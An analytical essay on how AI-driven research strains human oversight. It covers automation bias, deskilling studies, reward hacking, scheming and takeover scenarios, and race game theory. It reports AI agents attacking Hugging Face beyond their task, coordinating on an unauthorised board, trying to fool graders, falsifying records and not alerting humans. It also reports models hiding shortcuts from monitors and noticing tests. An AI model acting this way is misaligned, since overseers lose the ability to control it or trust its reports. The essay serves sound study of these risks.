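Reviewers who have the time and ability to find a mistake still have to look for it, and they find one less often as AI improves. If one change in 20 contains a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads 20 changes a day will find about one a day. If one in 1,000 does, the same reviewer will find about one every ten weeks. Automation bias is a natural response to finding mistakes so rarely.

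Most of the good experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. As NEJM Clinician describes it, they diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group received suggestions without errors, while researchers inserted serious mistakes into the suggestions given to the other. The group with flawed advice scored significantly worse on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning. According to Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, the group with sound advice scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Patel also says that the flawed-advice group's top diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often.

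Patel's trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to overcome automation bias. It can't establish Patel's broader conclusion that training cannot overcome the bias, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Both groups also had access to AI, so part of the gap between them may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

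People do sometimes override machines well. Specialists and senior clinicians agree with wrong AI output less often than non-specialists and juniors do, according to the same review. The software maintainers in METR's study would also have rejected many AI-written fixes, though some of those rejections may have been over style rather than errors. Still, maintainers know their code well and have a motive to reject bad fixes, because they have to live with whatever they accept.

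Conitzer's bail judge is a thought experiment, but colonoscopy provides evidence from ordinary working conditions. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The system switched on automatically for some days and off for others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the following three months, they found one in 25.3% of patients on the days with AI. The change was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Still, the tool had raised detection in many randomised trials, and here it brought no visible gain over the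 doctors' earlier performance.

People seem to search less for a problem when they expect a machine to find it. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest this. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps for them. In the other, doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancers when they expected AI support.

### Skill

On days without AI, the detection rate at the Polish centres fell to 22.4%, six percentage points below the rate before the tool arrived (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought over-reliance on AI partly explained it.

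Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take many more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for every difference. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

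A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting share after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two did about the same.

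The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, may differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop in Poland could therefore reflect a habit of relying on the tool that fades once doctors stop using it. That would be reassuring for medicine but less so for AI companies, which have no plans to take agents away from their engineers. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses, since doctors estimated polyp size themselves and some of the inexperienced ones performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

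Novices may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only web search and the instructions. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute the debugging gap to experience with errors, since the typical programmer ran into three without AI and one with it.

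How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
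| Had the assistant debug or verify the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the lowest scorers repeatedly asked an AI whether code was correct, which is roughly what a hurried reviewer does, and they were also slow.

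There are reasonable objections to drawing conclusions from this for AI companies. The programmers spent about an hour on the exercise, earned a flat fee and had no job that required them to know Trio. Their assistant used GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn less with modern agents, which demand less participation, but the trial did not test that. Still, even if AI can use a library, somebody needs to know it to debug the code when the AI makes a mistake that it cannot find itself.

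Other evidence points the same way, with an important exception. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help did worse after the researchers took it away, and people requested more help when it was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Elite competitors may be better at using AI to complement practice rather than avoid it, or the selection process may have removed people who avoided practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the limits of this kind of evidence. Experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants, while data sets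 with millions of observations usually contain no measure of learning.

A rapid transition may last months, and training an expert takes years, so a shortage of new experts would mostly hurt later. A loss of skill and knowledge among existing experts would matter sooner. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less AI R&D could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to identify problems. People who no longer build their company's systems will also know less about them, even if they are highly skilled.

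### Where checking has worked

Checking has held up best where people could verify the work without trusting the AI. When Claude rewrites training code to run faster, a computer can time the result and run the correctness checks. These checks take almost no effort per change, so they keep up with the volume. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, which is why maintainers would have turned down so many fixes that passed.

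When people have to judge, it helps if they know the subject well and have worked on the problem. The programmers who asked questions until they understood the AI's code got the best quiz scores, and those who only asked the AI to check it got the worst. Occasional work without AI may not be enough to maintain reviewers' skills, because the Polish doctors regularly worked without the tool and still did worse on those days than before they had it.

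*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a way to combine these approaches. Computers would do every check that can be mechanical, and people would have the final say on anything that changes a decision or a contract between parts of a system. Decisions are much rarer than changes, so an engineer with two hours a day could spend 12 minutes on each of ten decisions instead of 2.25 seconds on each of 3,200 lines. Agents would have to record every lasting choice they rely on, because people cannot review a decision they don't know about.

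This is a proposal, not a test result, and it depends on something correctly sorting the decisions that matter from the changes that don't. Anthropic already does a version of this sorting on its internal platform, where an automated monitor selects the few agent actions that people review. The reviewers may have time to examine each case properly, but they will not see a dangerous action that the monitor has classed as routine.

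## How misaligned AI could gain control while people still approve decisions

Most mistakes that get past an overloaded reviewer are ordinary bugs that people can fix later. A flaw in the aims of the AI doing the work is harder to fix. That AI writes the code, runs the tests and helps train the next model, so it produces much of the evidence people would use to find the flaw. Such an AI could gain control even if people approved every decision.

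### How one approval leads to the next

The problem would start in training, where developers reward a model when a person or a computer judges that it has succeeded. A model that finds an unintended way to earn the reward learns to use it again, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package but instead obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. After many such episodes, a model may have learned something closer to "get the reward" than "do the task", and nobody can tell the two apart as long as honest work is the easiest way to succeed.

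The model then has to pass its safety tests. Developers can only test it where a failure would do little harm, so they may never see an aim that affects its behaviour only when it has real power or a task it cannot complete honestly. The model may also detect that it is being tested. If it passes, the company gives it research work, which is a reasonable decision given its ability and test results.

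The model also shapes its successor by writing training tasks, grading answers, running experiments and helping draft the assessment of whether the next model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how this would work as a long-term plan. Agent N and human researchers would together estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the company would deploy Agent N+1, which would then help to assess Agent N+2. The early assessments matter most, because if one agent is wrongly judged safe, every later assessment comes partly from a system that should not have been trusted.

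A person approves each step after seeing good test scores, a summary of the experiments and perhaps a favourable review by another AI. Refusing would mean distrusting all of this evidence without a specific reason and delaying the company by weeks. At some point the company can no longer assess a new model without help from its existing ones. Refusing then achieves little, because any second opinion would also come from those models.

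*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) sketches how this could end in a takeover. Cotra helped METR investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In her sketch, agents set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on the company's computers without any person knowing. They weaken the monitoring and draw each new model into the group, while the company willingly hands over more and more of its work. Once governments and armed forces depend on the same systems, the group can seize power. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to take the first of these steps by early 2027. She told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that she is much less sure when AI will outperform human experts across the board. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice the group, but she doubts that they necessarily would.

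A misaligned AI could gain control by misleading the people who approve decisions, or it could gain control even though everyone acts honestly, because the safety research is wrong.

### Deception in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of the deceptive version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models, each doing more of the research on the next. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is a better AI researcher than any person, and its copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Nobody intended Agent-4 to be disloyal, but its training rewarded results more reliably than honesty, and it has come to treat the company's rules as constraints to work around. OpenBrain asks it to make the next model, Agent-5, safe, but it plans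 to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead.

The safety team becomes suspicious when Agent-4 does better at some alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) after the team adds random noise to its workings, which suggests that it had been holding back. Tools that examine its internal activity find it thinking about deception and takeover. The evidence is not conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. Somebody leaks a memo, which causes a public scandal, and an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do.

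The story has two endings, depending on the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Engineers apply quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, so people keep approving more power for it, until in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain restricts how copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that people can follow what they write, and brings in outside researchers, who establish that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain then returns to an older model and builds successors that reason in plain English. Humans stay in control, but in practice only a very small number of them hold it.

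The committee has the same evidence in both endings. Its members disagree about how far a pause would set them back in the race with China, so the scenario is as much about competition as about AI. It may be too optimistic in assuming that someone realises there is a decision to make and puts it to a vote.

So far the timeline has held up better than many readers expected. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic is about 1.9 times. That estimate is based on test scores rather than algorithms, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic looks about on schedule. OpenAI's progress has sped up much less, and the company looks well behind.

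The fastest acceleration in the AI 2027 scenario has not happened yet. The scenario requires AI's speed-up of AI research to grow from threefold to fiftyfold between January and September 2027, which depends on returns to research effort that nobody can estimate well. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

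The first public scandal came 15 months earlier than in the story, and the models behind it were much weaker and more careless than Agent-4. OpenAI's own staff, with no outside committee, decided to carry on after the early warnings and later to stop.

### Signs that models hide things or notice tests

A model that wanted to deceive its developers would have to hide its plans. Developers look for such plans mainly in the reasoning that models write out as they work through a problem. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported that the company had accidentally made this reasoning less reliable as evidence. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%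 to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

Google presented this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cotra wants the whole industry to keep its methods for monitoring models separate from its methods for rewarding them. Google's case shows how easily a company can break that rule accidentally. It does not show that the model was trying to hide anything, since a model can stop mentioning shortcuts simply because mentioning them lowered its reward.

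A deceptive model would also have to know when people were testing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Automated research could make tests easier to recognize. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would probably not do that, and a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

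A good test result is weaker evidence when the model may know it is being tested, because the person signing off wants to know how the model behaves the rest of the time. A model can still recognise a test without cheating, just as people can behave normally in exams.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the best evidence so far of what AI agents do when nobody is watching closely. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark of 898 tasks. Before the incident, 198 of these had never been solved by any of its models, and some were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came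 from the unsolved 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they expected an automated grader to check whether they had found the answer honestly, and most of those who joined the attack wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

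No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no right to give it.

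People at OpenAI also made decisions as these events unfolded. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders handling the response understood that agents had been communicating with each other, or why it mattered. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board.

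80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless". It looks reckless in hindsight, but the people who approved the restart had repaired what they thought was broken. The information they needed was already inside the company but had not reached them. This is quite close to the approval route described above, except that no AI had to lie.

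Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Activity against OpenAI's own systems set off an internal alarm on 19 July, and investigators connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

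### Bad safeguards or a bad sign?

Many people blame the incident on poor safeguards, and OpenAI partly agrees. It ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers, and it had not switched on the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. In a later experiment, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI has used the incident to improve its monitoring. A commenter on *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a LessWrong discussion, thought that proper isolation would have required few resources and that the company's culture must be broken.

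This explanation seems right about July, since better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. But it doesn't explain why the agents were so determined to cheat, which OpenAI traces to training. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, training reinforced attempts at this kind of cheating, and they became more common. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for still treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

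Other organisations besides OpenAI have isolated their tests poorly. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it blamed on a contractor's configuration error. In a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases, including some in which agents acted against their users' intentions or faked results. Companies in a hurry are likely to isolate their tests poorly too, since even specialists in AI safety have done so.

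The incident is weaker evidence about whether future systems will scheme, because the agents were trying to pass a test and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, describes a typical example of the worst cases, in which an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. Cotra thinks this could easily have been different. The agents concentrated on an automated grader because they had read that there would be one. She expects that if they had read that people would check their work, they would have put similar effort into fooling people. Nobody has tested this, because OpenAI had locked the main model away and METR could not run it.

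Cotra also wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is an impression, and it is hard to say what halfway would mean when the agents had no interest in power beyond passing the test. Still, about 7% of the transcripts that METR studied contained records that agents had falsified. The falsifications were small, obvious trials meant to fool the grader, but the human investigators also had to rely on the transcripts.

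The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, although Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR acknowledges that it would have struggled to tell if the model had misled it. Cotra told Patel that a strange mistake would not have made the investigators suspicious, because AI agents are often sloppy.

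### When nobody deceives anyone

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if research agents are not scheming or sabotaging anything, their sloppy work could give a company convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe.

The argument begins with a distinction between two kinds of research task. Some are "crisp", meaning that experts can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Others are "fuzzy", meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about whether the result is good. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely give a powerful model a chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply for the powerful model. On the hardest of these tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong.

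Scientists in other fields make bad judgements and recover from them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. But alignment researchers might not discover a mistake until a dangerous model has been released.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find, partly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might cut the noticeable errors to 5 and leave the other 50 in place. The research would then have 45% fewer errors, but reviewers would see 90% fewer and might trust it far more than they should.

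AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, as with the file name that gives away the test. Future agents may also rely on arguments that people cannot follow. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment, people chose the score the Claude agents tried to raise. If agents later invent the scores too, a flaw in one would affect every study that uses it.

Current models already oversell their work, especially when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Reviewers can still catch most such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the errors that will remain once the ones that are easy to catch are gone.

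Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rest on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, that a model that isn't scheming passes every study, and that each study has a 30% chance of missing a schemer. If the studies were independent, a schemer would pass all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, and ten good results would reduce the chance that the model is scheming to about 1 in 680,000. But because the studies share a theory, they could all miss a schemer for the same reason, so the actual chance could be much higher.

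Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would fail to detect a scheming model. After the same ten results, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 80. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would not change that figure. AI agents can write those papers very quickly, and agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, so the number of papers could grow without strengthening the evidence.

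Bowkis and colleagues see two main remedies, and neither is ready. One is to train agents on tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people cannot mark, but nobody could then confirm that it had. The other is scalable oversight, for example breaking a question into parts that people can judge. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could examine properly.

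The paper offers an argument with examples but does not estimate how often such errors would occur. Its claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is plausible but largely untested. Its point about shared assumptions is harder to dismiss, because it follows from simple probability and also applies to human research.

### Could AI speed up safety research just as much?

AI can also do safety research, so safety could keep up with capabilities. Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment, in which Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers, supports this to some extent. But researchers found the limits of that result by testing it on production-scale models, which was safe because today's models are not powerful enough for a failed attempt to matter much.

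Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a stronger version of the reply. He argues that hard-to-evaluate work also slows capabilities research and other sciences, so companies have a commercial reason to get better at evaluating it. He also thinks that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. But he cautions that mistakes may matter less in other fields than in alignment, and that better ways to evaluate work may arrive too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

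According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, a company can check its capabilities research against something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment research, however, depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and some of its failures would be permanent. This difference seems hard to get around.

Even if AI helped equally with building models and with establishing that they are safe, it could speed up the building more, because people may still have to make some of the safety judgements. Suppose that each job used to take 12 months, and that AI now works four times as fast as people. If AI can do all the building, the model is ready in 3 months. If 30% of the safety work consists of judgements that only people can make, that part still takes 3.6 months and the rest takes 2.1, for a total of 5.7 months. When the model is finished, the company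 can either wait 2.7 months for the rest of the safety work or release the model on the evidence it has.

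## Why companies and governments choose speed over caution

Some heads of AI companies say they would like to hold back a model until its safety work is finished, if their competitors did the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

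### Conitzer's game

Conitzer reduces the problem to a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other player gains nothing from that start. Each start also does expected damage d to each player.

Suppose the damages add up, so that if both players start, each suffers 2d. Whatever the rival does, starting gains a player 1 and adds d to that player's own damage, so it is the better choice whenever d is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is a loss when d is above 1/2. When d is between 1/2 and 1, both players therefore have good reason to start, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because each player ignores the damage it does to the other. If d is above 1, a player loses by starting,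 so neither starts.

The damages from two projects may not add together. If self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, two projects are no riskier than one. A player with d above 1 would never start alone, but once a rival has started, that player loses nothing more by joining and still gains the benefit of 1. "Nobody starts" and "everybody starts" are both stable, because neither player can do better by changing course alone.

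The table shows one player's results. The other player's are the mirror image.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | d = 3/4, damages add up | d = 3/2, damages add up | d = 3/2, second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Start | Stay out | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Stay out | Start | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Stay out | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conitzer illustrates the last column with two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable materials. If it is, one candle will burn down the whole house and everything in it, although Conitzer assumes that the people escape. Neither neighbour would take that risk living there alone. But if one lights candles every evening, the other can't protect their belongings by not lighting any.

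It seems crazy that the neighbours would end up lighting dangerous candles, since the obvious starting point is not to. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops began selling only big ones, each still expected the other to carry on. Similarly, AI companies got used to everyone pushing ahead when systems were weaker. Conitzer worries that the story makes the risks of recursive self-improvement sound better understood than they are.

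The two kinds of game need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to stay out, so an agreement needs enforcement. The neighbours only need to trust each other to stay out, and how much trust they need depends on the danger, d. If a second project adds no risk, a player should stay out only if the chance that the rival starts is below (d − 1)/d. That limit is one third when d is 3/2, but when d is 10, staying out is right even if the rival is 89% likely to start. Convincing people that the danger is large therefore makes restraint possible with much less trust.

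Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the extremes. If a second project adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 2/3 and 1. When d is between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes: both players start, or neither does. When d is above 2, neither player starts.

### More rivals and more information

Real races have more than two players, and the players know something about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less able team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

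Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, they all choose the safety level s = μ/(en), where μ is the maximum possible ability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If that exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and a team's recklessness matters only if it wins. Greater enmity lowers safety by raising the value of beating the others.

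Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' abilities usually raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have a chance. If everyone's ability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners too. But when enmity between teams is low and ability gives little advantage, the risk can be lower if abilities are public than if each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and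 a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

The surprising result about information depends on each team choosing once and for all, but real companies can watch each other and change their plans. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop AI until they decide to stop for good, and each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they always stop by a definite point, because the firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and follow. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster. So it may be dangerous for rivals to know how good each other's AI is, but useful for them to see each other stop.

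Somewhat faster detection can even make matters worse when firms are only moderately sure that their rivals are rational, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms have very little trust in each other's rationality, they always race to ruin.

In Fudenberg and Koh's newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can also slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster can strike whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research. If racing makes profits grow 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, firms that keep pace with it give up half of that growth. By the paper's formula, keeping pace is then more profitable for both firms only if racing brings a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Firms that care only about profit would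 accept any smaller risk, and a risk of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years.

Above that level, the result depends on how dangerous racing is. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace are both stable, as in the flammable house example. Racing stops being stable only at high risk. Firms in this model lose only future profits in a disaster, so executives who also want to avoid dying should slow down at lower levels of risk.

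Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep pace, because a firm can build a larger lead if they see its new abilities only after a delay. Anthropic, for example, completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

People in experiments don't calculate the way firms do in models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' taste for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant. In an AI race others share the danger, which ought to make people less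 careful still, though the experiment did not test this.

### The call to slow down

According to the models, people who want to slow down will hesitate to do so alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

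Some employees had stopped believing they could change their companies from inside. Jon Benton left Anthropic in late August or early September and warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Soon afterwards Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that went viral. A resignation like this can alert the public, but it also removes a cautious person from the company.

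In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow capability gains until safety work could keep up, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their misbehaviour.

Amodei's rivals agreed with him the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis had also agreed by evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These replies, like the exchange in January, are what the neighbours in the flammable house would say, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since it gains most when everybody else stops. Anthropic's essay of June 2026 warned that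 the incentive to "defect quietly" from a joint pause would be enormous, because whoever continued could take the lead. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) points out that the essay never mentioned China.

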